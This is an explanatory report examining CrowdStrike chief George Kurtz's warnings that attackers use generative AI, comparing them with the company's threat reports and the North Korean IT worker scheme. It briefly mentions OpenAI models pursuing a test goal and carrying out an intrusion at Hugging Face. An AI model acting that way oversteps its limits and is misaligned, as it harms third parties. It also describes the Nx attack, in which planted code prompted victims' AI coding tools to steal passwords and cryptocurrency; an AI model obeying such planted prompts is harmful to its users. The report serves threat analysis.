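# George Kurtz on attackers' use of generative AI for phishing, deepfakes and intrusion

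## What has George Kurtz said about attackers using generative AI?

Since 2023 George Kurtz, the co-founder and chief executive of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, has warned in interviews, keynotes and calls with investors that criminals and state-backed groups use generative AI to deceive people and break into networks. Cybercrime Magazine's *George Kurtz On The Genesis Of CrowdStrike* (2025) recounts that he first made his name with the book *Hacking Exposed*. He also worked in vulnerability management, which involves finding and repairing weaknesses in software, before he started CrowdStrike in 2011. The company, which is publicly traded and based in Austin, Texas, monitors customers' computers for break-ins, investigates intrusions and sells research on the groups behind them. Its customers include Target, Salesforce, Intel and the state government of Wyoming, according to *Cyberattacks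 are the No. 1 worry for business leaders* (Jones, 2024). It matters who is speaking because Kurtz's own statements, the company's press releases and its analysts' reports often differ in strength.

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or code on request. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, is the kind that produces text and code. An AI agent is a model that uses tools and carries out a series of steps with little human direction. Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get someone to give up credentials, money or access. Vishing is phishing by phone or other voice call, with either a human or synthetic voice. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video, image or audio that imitates a real person or disguises the speaker. Jones gives two examples: a phishing email without the typos that used to give such messages away, and a phone call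 in which a relative's cloned voice asks for money.

Kurtz claims that generative AI lowers the skill an attacker needs, makes deception more convincing, and makes attacks faster and more autonomous. He often combines these three claims, but each would need its own kind of evidence. If AI lowers the skill needed, inexperienced people should be carrying out attacks that were once beyond them. If it improves deception, more targets should be deceived. Speed is the easiest to measure, since an investigator can time an intrusion, but speed alone does not prove that AI was involved.

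### 2023 and 2024: an "arms race" and less skilled attackers

The earliest of Kurtz's well-known statements dates from 1 June 2023 (DP Tribune, *CrowdStrike CEO calls generative AI an 'arms race'*, 2023). He told Jim Cramer, who hosts an investment programme on CNBC, that "nation-state adversaries are using the same technologies" to try to defeat security systems, and added, "it's an arms race, and we think we're positioned well." In NBC Chicago's account, *CrowdStrike CEO Calls Generative A.I. an ‘Arms Race’*, he named no group or attack and gave no figures. He was making the modest claim that state-backed attackers were trying the same tools as everyone else that spring.

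He was far more specific in September 2023, in his keynote at Fal.Con, CrowdStrike's annual conference. He discussed "Patch Tuesday", the day each month on which Microsoft publishes its security fixes. Attackers can find the original flaw by taking a fix apart and analyzing its code, but Kurtz said that very few people can do this. He then described how generative AI might do the work. It would download the patch as soon as it appeared, disassemble it, locate the flaw and write an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. Criminals would then put the exploit in a toolkit for sale or deliver it through a phishing campaign, which was the only role phishing had in his example. He said none of this would take much effort, know-how or time. CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2023* (2023) reports that he placed it "on the horizon", so it was a forecast.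 He was therefore already predicting that AI would make attacks faster, as well as reduce the skill they require, before the agents of 2026.

In early 2024, Kurtz's main theme was attackers' skill. In March he told Cramer that CrowdStrike had discussed on its earnings call the prospect of "more adversaries with lower skill levels, but operating at a much higher skill level". He said generative AI was democratising "very esoteric techniques and attacks". CNBC's *CrowdStrike CEO says cybercriminals are leveling up* reports the interview, which had aired by 7 March, when l33tdawg (2024) reposted the article on a hacking news site.

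This version of the claim had some support from people who don't sell security products. Arthur Conklin, a professor of information security at the University of Houston, told Jones that AI would help state-backed hackers only "a little bit", because "they already have people with insane skills". For ordinary criminals, he expected, "it will help them incredibly". This was an expert's prediction, not a measurement, but it fits Kurtz's claim and adds that the least skilled attackers should gain the most. At the time, Kurtz still stressed that the basic methods of attack change little. "There are only so many ways to rob a bank," he said in the same article, to explain why his company looks for suspicious behaviour instead of particular weapons.

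### 2025 and early 2026: speed, malware and false employees

In another CNBC interview, in March 2025, Kurtz said CrowdStrike had recorded a breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another, of 51 seconds. He also described North Koreans who get remote jobs at well-known companies and have their work laptops sent to "a laptop farm", where a helper keeps them running so that the workers appear to be local. In the report carried by NBC Philadelphia, *CrowdStrike CEO describes the escalating threat of foreign hackers*, he didn't attribute either the speed or the false hires to AI. He did discuss AI agents in the interview, but as something companies would have to buy new products to protect.

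By September 2025, Kurtz was attributing attackers' increased speed to AI. "It used to be weeks, then days, then hours and minutes. Now it's seconds," he said in an interview reported in SiliconANGLE's *At CrowdStrike Fal.con, CEO George Kurtz says AI can help it become* (2025). In his Fal.Con keynote that day, he returned to attackers' skill, saying generative AI had made them more sophisticated and had also "multiplied more of them", with more people capable of advanced attacks than two years earlier. CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2025* (2025) prints the passage at length, but the passage doesn't include a count of these new attackers.

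In October 2025, at a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia, Kurtz described malware that arrives as a script and prompts an AI model to work out what kind of machine it has landed on, which data are worth stealing and where to go next. Ordinary malware usually waits for instructions from an operator over a network connection, which defenders can look for. According to Kurtz, the new kind needs no such connection. TBPN Digest's *George Kurtz on CrowdStrike's NVIDIA partnership* (2025) is a weak source for these remarks because it paraphrases him without quoting him. It reports that he confirmed such malware exists outside the laboratory, but it names no victim. He raised "autonomous malware" again in January 2026 on the *All-In* podcast, adding that it leaves a unique fingerprint with each attack. That would defeat security tools that recognise malware by comparing it with known samples.

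Kurtz came closest to addressing AI and deception in the same podcast. He said that CrowdStrike had found first 40 and then hundreds of North Korean operatives working inside American companies, and that they had got in with AI-generated résumés and LinkedIn profiles (Haider, 2026). "Why break in when you can just log in?" he asked. The claim that these workers disguise their faces in video interviews comes from CrowdStrike's analysts, who wrote in a 2025 report quoted by Fortune (2025) that the group "very likely" uses real-time deepfake technology. Kurtz does not make that claim in any of the interviews and keynotes described here. He has fewer recorded statements on deception than on his other two themes, and has mostly left the subject to his staff.

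### 2026: from unskilled people to agents

Kurtz's warnings became much stronger in the spring of 2026, after the AI company Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic at first restricted access to it. In remarks published in April, he returned to his worry of 2023, saying that AI would find vulnerabilities nobody had found before. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike CEO warns AI will trigger explosion of cyber attacks* (2026) quotes him as saying "you're going to have less time to actually patch these vulnerabilities". On 3 June he told investors that the new models could put the means of destruction into far more hands. "Now any human or agent can be a vibe hacker or worse," he said, according to Constellation Research's *CrowdStrike delivers strong Q1, ups outlook*. In 2024 he had warned about people of limited skill using good tools, but now he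 included AI agents among the possible attackers. A vibe hacker, by analogy with "vibe coding", is someone who describes an attack in ordinary language and lets the AI work out the technical side.

Kurtz built his Fal.Con keynote of 1 September 2026 around that idea. For years, he said, the industry had ranked attackers in a pyramid, with activists at the bottom, criminals in the middle and states at the top, because only states could pay for the talent, tools and patience that serious attacks required. He said that scarcity was over: "The new apex predator is the agent," and the nation state had given way to the "agent state", in which every attacker has the capabilities of a government. He also dismissed his own favourite statistic, breakout time, as a measure of "human speed with better tools". CrowdStrike had reported averages of 62, 48 and then 29 minutes, with a fastest case of 27 seconds.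 (CrowdStrike (2026) gives seconds in its press release; CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026) misprints the figure as minutes.) Kurtz said attacks now happen at "inference speed", the time a model takes to turn an input into an output, and "there's actually no time at all to deal with these attacks".

This claim goes well beyond the evidence he offered for it. His main example was the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the agents responsible were OpenAI's own models pursuing a test goal. The case shows what agents can do, but not that criminals have agents of that quality, let alone that every criminal does. Sam Rubin of Unit 42, the threat research arm of CrowdStrike's competitor Palo Alto Networks, offered better evidence for the general trend. He described a live investigation in which an attacker used an agentic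 framework to exploit 50 vulnerabilities and attack paths in 10 hours, which he thought would take human attackers a couple of weeks. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO* reports both men's remarks. Ten hours is alarmingly fast for an attack on that scale, but it still leaves defenders some time to respond.

On 2 December 2026, again on Cramer's programme, Kurtz called the threat environment "probably the worst that I've seen in my career". He played down rogue agents and focused instead on toolkits that let ordinary attackers use fleets of agents. He said one of them, called Artx and developed in China, now exists in 12,000 versions, and the user only has to type a request such as "I want to break into this company". This combines his earlier claims about skill and autonomy, since an attacker needs no skill if the agents supply it. Over three and a half years, Kurtz's emphasis has moved from AI teaching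 attackers to AI doing the work for them.

### The "almost half" figure

In the same interview, Kurtz said that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted. Thoelcke (2026) paraphrases this claim in *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* and reports no definition of "AI-assisted". The term might cover anything from a criminal using a chatbot to tidy up one phishing email to an agent carrying out a whole intrusion. It is also unclear whether "attacks" means attempts that CrowdStrike's software blocked, successful break-ins, or both. Depending on these definitions, the figure could reflect a transformation of cybercrime or only criminals' routine use of chatbots.

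The figure also covers only one month, with no comparable count for an earlier month, so it cannot show a trend. The article's headline states it as a general fact about the present, which is more than Kurtz is reported to have said. He did compare the number of vulnerabilities discovered with that of a year earlier, "17,000 versus 4,000", but Thoelcke gives neither the source of these counts nor the period they cover.

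### A seller of security

Kurtz sells protection against the threat he describes, and his warnings tend to come in the same week as company news.

| Date | Warning | Company news | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2023 | "Arms race" interview | Quarterly results the day before | NBC Chicago |
| September 2023 | Patch Tuesday keynote | New AI features; planned purchase of the startup Bionic | CRN |
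| March 2024 | Low-skilled attackers | Recent earnings call, which he cited | CNBC |
| March 2025 | 51-second breakout | Quarterly results the evening before | NBC Philadelphia |
| 16 September 2025 | More attackers, and faster ones | New line of security agents; purchase of the startup Pangea | SiliconANGLE |
| 3 June 2026 | "Any human or agent" | Made on the earnings call itself | Constellation Research |
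| 1 September 2026 | "Agent state" keynote | Launch of SafeMind, AI models for defenders | CRN |
| 2 December 2026 | "Almost half" | Third-quarter results, which he cited | Thoelcke |

Part of this has an innocent explanation, since business television invites chief executives when they have results to discuss, and companies hold conferences to present products. The *All-In* interview does not fit the pattern either. But the warnings also use some of the same language as the sales pitch. Two days before the "arms race" interview, CrowdStrike (2023) launched its chatbot Charlotte AI and said in the press release that it "democratizes security". Nine months later, Kurtz warned that generative AI democratises attacks. At Fal.Con 2026 he said that attackers had frontier AI and defenders did not, then added, "That changes now." The slogan "The Agent State Has Arrived" has since appeared in a banner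 on the company's website, above *The FAMOUS CHOLLIMA Files*, a CrowdStrike video about the North Korean workers.

Kurtz openly says that AI is good for CrowdStrike's business. "Ever since Mythos, we've seen growth in our business," he told analysts on a call in August 2026 (Alspach, 2026, *CrowdStrike Is ‘Cybersecurity's Infrastructure Layer’ For AI Era*). That month he also called securing companies' use of AI "the largest market opportunity in our history" (ITPro, *'The threat landscape is moving so quickly'*). In December he spoke of "tailwinds" on the same programme where he described the worst threats of his career. Thoelcke reports that quarterly revenue had risen 28% to $1.58 billion and that the shares had gained 22% in a week.

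A security vendor can, however, see intrusions that outsiders cannot. Victims seldom publish the details of a break-in, but CrowdStrike's software runs on their machines and, by the company's account to SiliconANGLE, records trillions of security events a day. Its researchers found the North Korean workers after noticing odd signs of remote-control tools on customers' computers while developing detection algorithms. The employers had often suspected nothing. In Haider's report, Kurtz says that one manager, on hearing that an employee was probably a North Korean operative, asked whether the company really had to let him go, because "he did such good work".

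Still, this access provides much better evidence of intrusions than of attackers' use of AI. Software on a victim's computer can record that someone opened a malicious attachment and how quickly the intruder moved afterwards. It often won't record whether a person or a chatbot wrote the email, because that happened on the attacker's side. CrowdStrike may have other ways of telling, such as AI-written code left behind on a machine or an attacker's own logs. But it hasn't published its method, so nobody outside the company can check how it arrived at "almost half".

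## What do CrowdStrike's threat reports show, and how were they presented?

CrowdStrike publishes its Global Threat Report each February, covering the previous calendar year. Kurtz signs the foreword, the company's intelligence analysts write the chapters, and the press office announces the findings on the day of release. The analysts had little to report about AI in 2023 and much more by 2025, but they were consistently more cautious than the press office and usually more cautious than Kurtz. They give each group they track a two-word name, in which the second word identifies the group's type or country, such as SPIDER for a criminal gang, BEAR for Russia and CHOLLIMA for North Korea.

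### 2023 and 2024: from "rarely observed" to "pivotal"

CrowdStrike's *2024 Global Threat Report* says the company "rarely observed" generative AI supporting intrusions in 2023, and describes two probable cases. In February a gang called INDRIK SPIDER visited ChatGPT while stealing passwords from a victim's account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, apparently to learn its way around Azure. It used Google and Bing for the same purpose. Later that year another gang, SCATTERED SPIDER, ran a script whose layout resembled the output of Llama 2, an LLM made by Meta. Both gangs already knew how to break into companies, so neither case supports the warning about low-skilled attackers that Kurtz gave on television soon afterwards.

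The analysts added that their view was "likely incomplete" because they had few observations, AI-written material may carry no sign of its origin, and attackers may hide their use of it. Kurtz's foreword was also fairly restrained. He wrote that generative AI "has the potential to lower the barrier of entry". In the press release, CrowdStrike (2024) described state-backed groups and hacktivists as "experimenting". But a pull quote printed beside the analysts' caveats declared that generative AI "has massively democratized computing to improve adversary operations".

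A year later, in the foreword to CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* (2025), Kurtz wrote that generative AI had "played a pivotal role in sophisticated cyberattack campaigns in 2024". He also called malicious use of AI "largely iterative and evolutionary" there. Both statements can be true, because AI can matter a great deal to an old kind of fraud. But his examples of the pivotal role were fake North Korean job candidates and election disinformation, which are not what most readers would understand by "sophisticated cyberattack campaigns".

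CrowdStrike's analysts were still finding very little use of AI in intrusions themselves. They wrote that many attackers were "likely still familiarizing themselves" with LLMs, and that confirmed cases of AI helping to develop exploits remained rare. One attacker had probably used AI to write an exploit for a flaw in a firewall product, but it didn't work. A ransomware gang had probably used an LLM to write a script that destroyed a victim's data. The analysts inferred this from the formatting of the script's comments and the lack of similar code in public. Such uses are hard to confirm, and even in their first confirmed case of a criminal using AI in malicious spam, the analysts described the material as "likely LLM-generated content".

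### The 442% rise in vishing

The most quoted number from the 2025 report concerns vishing. In the press release, CrowdStrike (2025) claimed that "AI-driven phishing and impersonation tactics fueled a 442% increase" between the first and second halves of 2024. The number comes from OverWatch, the CrowdStrike team that searches customers' systems for intruders, which detected these vishing intrusions:

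| First half of 2024 | Intrusions | Second half of 2024 | Intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | July | 11 |
| February | 5 | August | 10 |
| March | 3 | September | 33 |
| April | 10 | October | 55 |
| May | 20 | November | 64 |
| June | 9 | December | 93 |
| Total | 49 | Total | 266 |

The second total exceeds the first by 217, an increase of 442.9%, which CrowdStrike rounds down. The base is small, as OverWatch found 315 vishing intrusions in the whole year. July and August together had fewer than May and June, and nearly all the growth came from September onwards.

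The analysts' section on vishing doesn't mention AI. They attributed the shift towards deceiving people partly to better security software, since telephoning an employee may be easier than getting malware past it. Most of the callers posed as IT support staff. A gang called CURLY SPIDER, for instance, would flood an employee's inbox with spam, then telephone and offer to fix the problem. The employee would open a remote support session, and the gang would use it to plant a hidden account. In one case this took less than four minutes, and the gang spent most of that time checking the connection and getting past access barriers.

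The press office named CURLY SPIDER, CHATTY SPIDER and PLUMP SPIDER immediately after its claim about AI. The analysts' account of how these three gangs work doesn't mention AI. CHATTY SPIDER emailed people about a supposed unpaid bill and waited for them to telephone. The analysts also found gangs advertising on criminal forums for English-speaking callers with experience of remote support tools. Gangs with convincing synthetic voices would have had less need to recruit callers.

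Some callers may have used AI in ways that left no trace, such as to write a script for the conversation. The analysts described deepfake fraud, including a theft of $25.6 million, but in a separate chapter and without linking it to the vishing count. The increase in vishing and the concern about AI were both real, but the press office joined them with the word "fueled". Kurtz avoided this mistake in his foreword, where he gave the 442% increase and the role of AI as separate points.

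CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, a companion volume published in August 2026 and covering the year to June, records a further rise in vishing, with twice as many intrusions in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. In the introduction, the analysts attribute the method's appeal to "human-to-human interaction". The press office repeated the figure, this time without attributing the increase to AI.

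### The 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries"

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) reported "an 89% increase in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025. An AI-enabled adversary is an attacking group that has used AI somewhere in its operations. Kurtz's foreword and the company's blog post on the report (CrowdStrike, 2026) kept close to this wording. The headline of the company's press release was "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%", although the body of the release referred to the adversaries. The shorter version then appeared in the trade press, where Palmer's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reported that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled.

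The number of attacks by AI-enabled adversaries can be much larger than the number of attacks that used AI. For example, a gang might break into 50 companies one year and 100 the next, using a chatbot to write a script for one of the second year's break-ins. Attacks by this AI-enabled adversary would have risen by 100%, but only one would have involved AI.

CrowdStrike appears to have counted in the first way. The analysts' chart of AI threats names four groups, including the ransomware gang PUNK SPIDER, and gives four increases in incidents from 2024 to 2025: 109%, 134%, 16% and 88%. In their ransomware chapter, they report that PUNK SPIDER carried out 198 intrusions in 2025, 134% more than the year before (which implies about 85 in 2024). The gang's AI-assisted attacks are unlikely to have grown at exactly the same rate as its attacks in general. The 109% also fits the press office's statement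 that FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's activity had "more than doubled".

The chart, and probably the 89% as well, seems to cover everything done by groups known to use AI. This is an inference, because CrowdStrike has not published its calculation. The two rates for PUNK SPIDER would also match if the gang had used AI in the same proportion of its intrusions in both years, but the analysts don't claim that it did.

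On that reading, the figure still shows that groups using AI became much more active. Their activity probably grew faster than other attackers' too, since CrowdStrike's count of all hands-on intrusions rose by only 27% in the year to June 2025, although the periods and definitions differ. But the figure doesn't show whether AI caused the growth. A group that attacks more often gives analysts more chances to find an AI-written script and label the group AI-enabled, so some groups may be on the list because they attacked often.

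The same doubt applies to Kurtz's statement in December 2026, reported by Thoelcke, that almost half of recent attacks were AI-assisted. If CrowdStrike counted by group, one prolific group could account for much of the total. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA alone carried out 44% of the intrusions against technology companies in the year to June 2026.

### Breakout time

Kurtz's favourite statistic, average breakout time, has the longest record. It measures how long criminal intruders take to move from the first compromised machine to another. The average fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84 in 2022, 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. CrowdStrike calls the latest change "a 65% increase in speed", which means that attackers took about 40% less time.

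The press office wrote that the average breakout time fell "as AI accelerated attacks". Kurtz also wrote in the 2026 foreword that AI had shortened the time between an attacker's entry and the damage. The analysts don't mention AI on the page that presents the averages. Breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they fell by about a quarter in 2023, when the analysts "rarely observed" AI in intrusions. The drop in 2025 was the steepest of the series, so AI may have contributed, but something else had been speeding attackers up for years. One likely cause is the use of stolen passwords and legitimate software, which let intruders work without installing malware. Detections without malware rose from 51% of the total in 2020 to 82% in 2025.

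Kurtz also cited an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes. The analysts' timeline shows that this was another CHATTY SPIDER attack, on an American law firm. The gang persuaded an employee to grant access through Microsoft's remote support tool. When the firewall blocked the first file-transfer program it tried, the gang switched to Google Drive. OverWatch detected the gang before it had finished. The analysts describe no use of AI in the attack.

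### What the analysts found in intrusions

The 2026 report contains good evidence that attackers use AI after they have broken in. The gang PUNK SPIDER used scripts written by Google's Gemini to extract passwords from backup software. It probably also used scripts from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to shut down databases and destroy evidence of the intrusion. The analysts judged that such scripts did not fundamentally change how the gang worked but could make it significantly better at essential tasks.

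In mid-2025 the Russian group FANCY BEAR sent Ukrainian government bodies malware called LAMEHUG, which used an LLM to generate its commands. LAMEHUG contained prompts that it sent over the internet to Qwen, a Chinese model on the Hugging Face platform. The model replied with commands for collecting information about the computer and copying documents. Because the commands aren't in the file, as they are in ordinary malware, this method may help malware get past security tools that inspect a file before it runs.

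The analysts wrote that LAMEHUG showed no "meaningful increase in effectiveness or sophistication compared to traditional malware", and they considered it an experiment. The press office cited LAMEHUG as a sign of accelerating AI use but left out this assessment. LAMEHUG is also the closest example in the report to the malware that Kurtz described in October 2025, which prompts a model to decide where to go next. However, LAMEHUG made no such decisions. Its developers had written the prompts in advance, and it needed a connection to the model.

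A more serious case came in August 2025, when an unidentified attacker inserted malicious code into Nx, a set of software packages that developers download. The code prompted AI coding tools already installed on the victims' machines to produce commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to the attack at more than 90 of its customers.

The evidence about deception is thinner. A gang used AI to translate its lures into Ukrainian, and Chinese intelligence services used it to invent consulting firms that approached former American officials on recruitment sites. These examples show that attackers find AI useful, but the analysts gave no figures on how many more people it helped them deceive.

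The analysts judged overall that AI "primarily enhances established tactics" and had not created new kinds of attack. Some attackers had used AI agents that needed little supervision, but evidently not at scale. The analysts partly disagreed with Kurtz, who wrote in the foreword that AI had "elevated less sophisticated threat actors". They thought that moderately resourced groups such as PUNK SPIDER gained most, whereas less skilled attackers attempted more but often missed errors in the AI's output. Two kinds of ransomware had the same encryption flaws, which the analysts traced to templates from WormGPT, an AI model without safeguards. Their view of who gains most goes against the prediction by Arthur Conklin, the Houston professor, that AI would help ordinary criminals most, if "ordinary" means unskilled.

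### The August 2026 Threat Hunting Report

Six months later, the analysts' view was closer to Kurtz's. The Threat Hunting Report says LLMs raise the "capability floor" because less skilled attackers can now produce fairly robust scripts that handle errors and sometimes evade detection. Both criminals and state-backed groups routinely used AI, most often to generate commands or malicious code once inside a network. This was a clear increase from 2023, when CrowdStrike devoted a full page to two probable cases.

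CrowdStrike (2026) announced that AI was "now embedded across modern adversary operations". Yet total intrusions rose by only about 4%, after rising 27% the year before. If AI had greatly multiplied the number of capable attackers, as Kurtz said in September 2025, one would expect a larger increase. The analysts' explanation is that attackers now prefer complex campaigns to high-volume ones. The comparison is also hard to interpret because earlier editions of the report counted only hands-on intrusions and this one added automated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). If the previous year's total excludes automated attacks, hands-on intrusions may have fallen.

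The press office also claimed that attackers were using AI "to exploit vulnerabilities within hours". For flaws that researchers had demonstrated with published code, 88% of the exploitation that CrowdStrike saw in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release. But the analysts noted that this pattern "predates the widespread integration of frontier AI into vulnerability research", and they expected AI to shorten the interval further. They were less careful in their introduction, where they wrote that AI was already "collapsing the window".

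Another statistic, about detection leads, caused more confusion. These are suspicious events that OverWatch's systems flag for its staff to examine, and AI agents now trigger 2.5 times as many of them as people do. *CrowdStrike Says AI Has Become Both a Weapon and a Target* (2026), an article about attackers from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, presented this as AI-driven activity overtaking human activity. But in a blog post CrowdStrike (2026) linked the figure to the spread of AI among its customers, which makes attacks harder to tell apart from "expected AI-driven behavior". Many of the agents must therefore be the customers' own. Leads are also a poor guide to attacks, because OverWatch handles 14 million of them a day but sends customers about 36,000 alerts a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads.

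The report's data end in June 2026, and CrowdStrike has since described more autonomous attacks. In September Adam Meyers, who heads the analysts' division, said the company had tracked 26 "agentic adversaries" in 30 days (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). In October CrowdStrike published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), about a campaign in which an attacker took data from financial institutions. ARTEX is probably the toolkit that appears as "Artx" in Thoelcke's account of Kurtz's December interview, in which case his warning about it is based on at least one campaign that did real damage.

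### The limits of the data

CrowdStrike mainly sees what happens to its customers. Its intrusion counts don't include a pensioner tricked by a cloned voice into sending money, or a small business that buys its security software from another company or has none. Attackers also look for gaps in what CrowdStrike can see on its customers' networks. PUNK SPIDER, for example, prefers to encrypt files from a machine without security software, and in one case it used a webcam.

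CrowdStrike cannot see most of attackers' conversations with chatbots. Its analysts may have found AI most often in scripts and commands only because those stay on the victim's machine, so their counts of AI use could be too low, even where the press office's claims are too strong.

The reports' totals are as hard to check as Kurtz's "almost half". In the method note on its web page for the Threat Hunting Report, CrowdStrike (2026) attributes everything to its "proprietary threat intelligence" and says some statistics may cover only "specific date ranges" within the year, but it doesn't list the incidents behind the totals.

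The press office's errors also tend to suit a company that sells security. Besides the claims about vishing and the 89%, it announced in February 2026 that "42% of vulnerabilities were exploited before public disclosure". The analysts had written that the number of flaws exploited before disclosure rose by 42%, which is different from their share of all flaws. But a commercial motive doesn't always produce alarm about AI. Sophos, a competitor with much the same incentive, introduced its report on attackers, *Nowhere, man* (2026), by remarking that AI hype "didn't deliver a sea change for practical defense".

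## How do North Korean IT workers use AI, and how many companies have they entered?

CrowdStrike's fullest example of AI-assisted deception is the North Korean group FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, whose members are mostly after salaries. The group places IT workers in foreign companies under false identities and sends malware to genuine job-seekers through fake interviews. According to *Famous Chollima*, a profile on CrowdStrike's website, the group has been active since at least 2018 and probably works for the government department that funds North Korea's missiles and nuclear weapons. It was operating years before ChatGPT appeared, so generative AI didn't make the scheme possible, though it may have improved it.

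### The scheme, step by step

A worker first needs an identity, usually an American one. The North Koreans buy some identities from their owners and steal others, Fortune reports. Prosecutors in Ohio allege that members of one network filed false employment records with three federal agencies in the names of more than 25 identity-theft victims, according to Otto's *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (2026). AI mainly helps create the face. In the 2026 Global Threat Report, CrowdStrike's analysts wrote that the group used AI image-editing services to create its personas. The name and personal details still come from a real victim or are made up by a forger, and someone has to forge matching documents.

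AI can then write the text of the worker's LinkedIn profile and résumé. Applicants' references and portfolios are frequently AI-generated too, according to the law firm Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026). The group has also invented companies, with AI-generated websites, email systems and accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub. CrowdStrike's analysts called this the most advanced use of AI they had seen from any attacker in the year to June 2026. They didn't say what the companies were for, but a fake firm could presumably serve as a candidate's former employer.

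The security firm Nisos, working with the FBI, identified at least 20 North Korean operatives who had applied for at least 160,000 jobs, or about 8,000 each. This figure comes second-hand from a blog post, *Inside North Korea's Shadow Workforce* (2026), and doesn't measure how many applications succeeded. According to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), a public notice dated 13 October, the workers also pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to fill in applications by hand, so software doesn't send them all.

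In job interviews, North Korean IT workers could use AI to generate their answers, their faces or both. In 2024, CrowdStrike's analysts noticed that many candidates' answers seemed to come from somewhere else, and thought LLMs "likely" produced them. This is a reasonable guess, although a colleague off camera could also have supplied the answers.

The evidence for deepfake faces is weaker than the publicity suggests. CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report* (2025) says in its introduction that workers "reportedly" use real-time deepfakes in video interviews, which implies that the analysts relied at least partly on other people's accounts. The company kept "reportedly" in its blog post on the report (CrowdStrike, 2025), but its press office dropped the word and listed "conducting deepfake interviews" among the group's activities (CrowdStrike, 2025). Fortune quoted the analysts' phrase "very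 likely", which is more confident than "reportedly" but less confident than the press office's wording.

Otto reports that CrowdStrike has since found that some workers disguise a video capture card as an ordinary webcam. The card takes in video from another device, so the employer may not be seeing what the laptop's own camera sees. That video could still show a real face, so the finding doesn't show how common deepfakes are.

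Many workers pay someone else to stand in for them, which is simpler than using a deepfake. The FBI says they hire Americans to appear on camera and freelancers abroad to do entire interviews. They also pay Americans to give fingerprints and take drug tests, which a deepfake can't do. They look for people in financial difficulty, and some workers claim to be Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine.

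After the worker is hired, the employer sends a laptop to what it thinks is the new employee's home. It actually goes to a helper's laptop farm, because the computer has to be physically in the right country. Fortune describes helpers switching on the machines each morning so that the workers can control them from abroad. Trey Michael Nolte, whom the Ohio prosecutors name as a co-conspirator but have not charged, allegedly kept about two dozen laptops online and moved more than $320,000 through accounts in false names. None of the sources describes a role for AI at this stage.

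AI probably helps the workers most with the job itself. CrowdStrike's analysts named ChatGPT, Gemini and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, among the workers' tools, along with AI-equipped messaging services that help one person manage several accounts. According to Skadden, the assistants produce mediocre code, but it is good enough for one worker to hold several jobs without any employer complaining.

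Most of these workers can program without AI. A joint alert from the FBI and other agencies in July 2026 says they often have "high-level skills". They therefore don't fit Kurtz's warning about unskilled people who suddenly become capable attackers. AI lets skilled people take on more work, and so does cheap labour. The FBI says workers increasingly get a job and then pay a freelancer a fraction of the salary to do it, usually someone in Pakistan, India or Nigeria.

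The FBI estimates that the North Korean state takes 85–90% of the workers' earnings. Some workers also steal data and demand payment after an employer fires them, and a few have sent hired helpers to threaten people in person.

CrowdStrike's analysts found that most of the workers wanted the salary and only some took code or intellectual property. But the FBI says they "almost always" take data, because their superiors require most of them to record their screens. Both may be right, since the recording takes place on the worker's own computer, sometimes several connections away from the employer's laptop, where CrowdStrike's software can't detect it.

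### "Occasionally" or "at every stage"?

CrowdStrike has changed its description of how much the North Korean workers use AI several times. In February 2025 its analysts wrote that the workers were "occasionally using genAI tools" to deceive recruiters. That August they called the group the most proficient user of generative AI among the attackers they track, and wrote that it had infiltrated companies "by leveraging GenAI at every stage of the hiring and employment process". The analysts' head, Adam Meyers, told CyberScoop much the same. The press office announced that the group used AI "to automate every phase". By February 2026 the analysts were describing AI use in "several phases".

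The analysts' statements from February and August 2025 don't necessarily conflict. A group can use AI at every stage of its work without using it in most job applications, and "occasionally" referred only to the deception of recruiters. The August report also covered a later period, though the two periods overlap in the second half of 2024. The word "automate" is harder to justify, because people still have to receive the laptops, and the FBI's notice suggests that the scheme employs more people than before.

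The analysts' word "by" is also questionable, because it makes AI the reason the workers got in. We would need to know how often they succeeded without AI to establish that. The indictments described below begin in 2018 and 2019, before modern chatbots were available, so stolen identities and paid helpers must have been enough to get past at least some employers.

Kurtz's own account of how the workers use AI is narrower than his press office's. The uses he mentioned on *All-In*, for résumés and LinkedIn profiles, are among the best supported by evidence.

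### CrowdStrike's counts

CrowdStrike has published several figures for the size of the scheme that count different things. The first came in August 2024, when CrowdStrike (2024) announced that the group had infiltrated over 100 companies, most of them American technology firms. CrowdStrike gives another figure on a web page promoting its events, for the companies it had warned by that December.

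| Period | Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to August 2024 | Over 100 | Companies infiltrated | CrowdStrike press office |
| 2024 | 304 | Incidents of all kinds, nearly 40% of them insider cases | CrowdStrike analysts |
| Up to December 2024 | Over 200 | Companies told that they had hired an operative | CrowdStrike website |
| July 2024 to June 2025 | Over 320 | Companies infiltrated, up 220% | CrowdStrike analysts |
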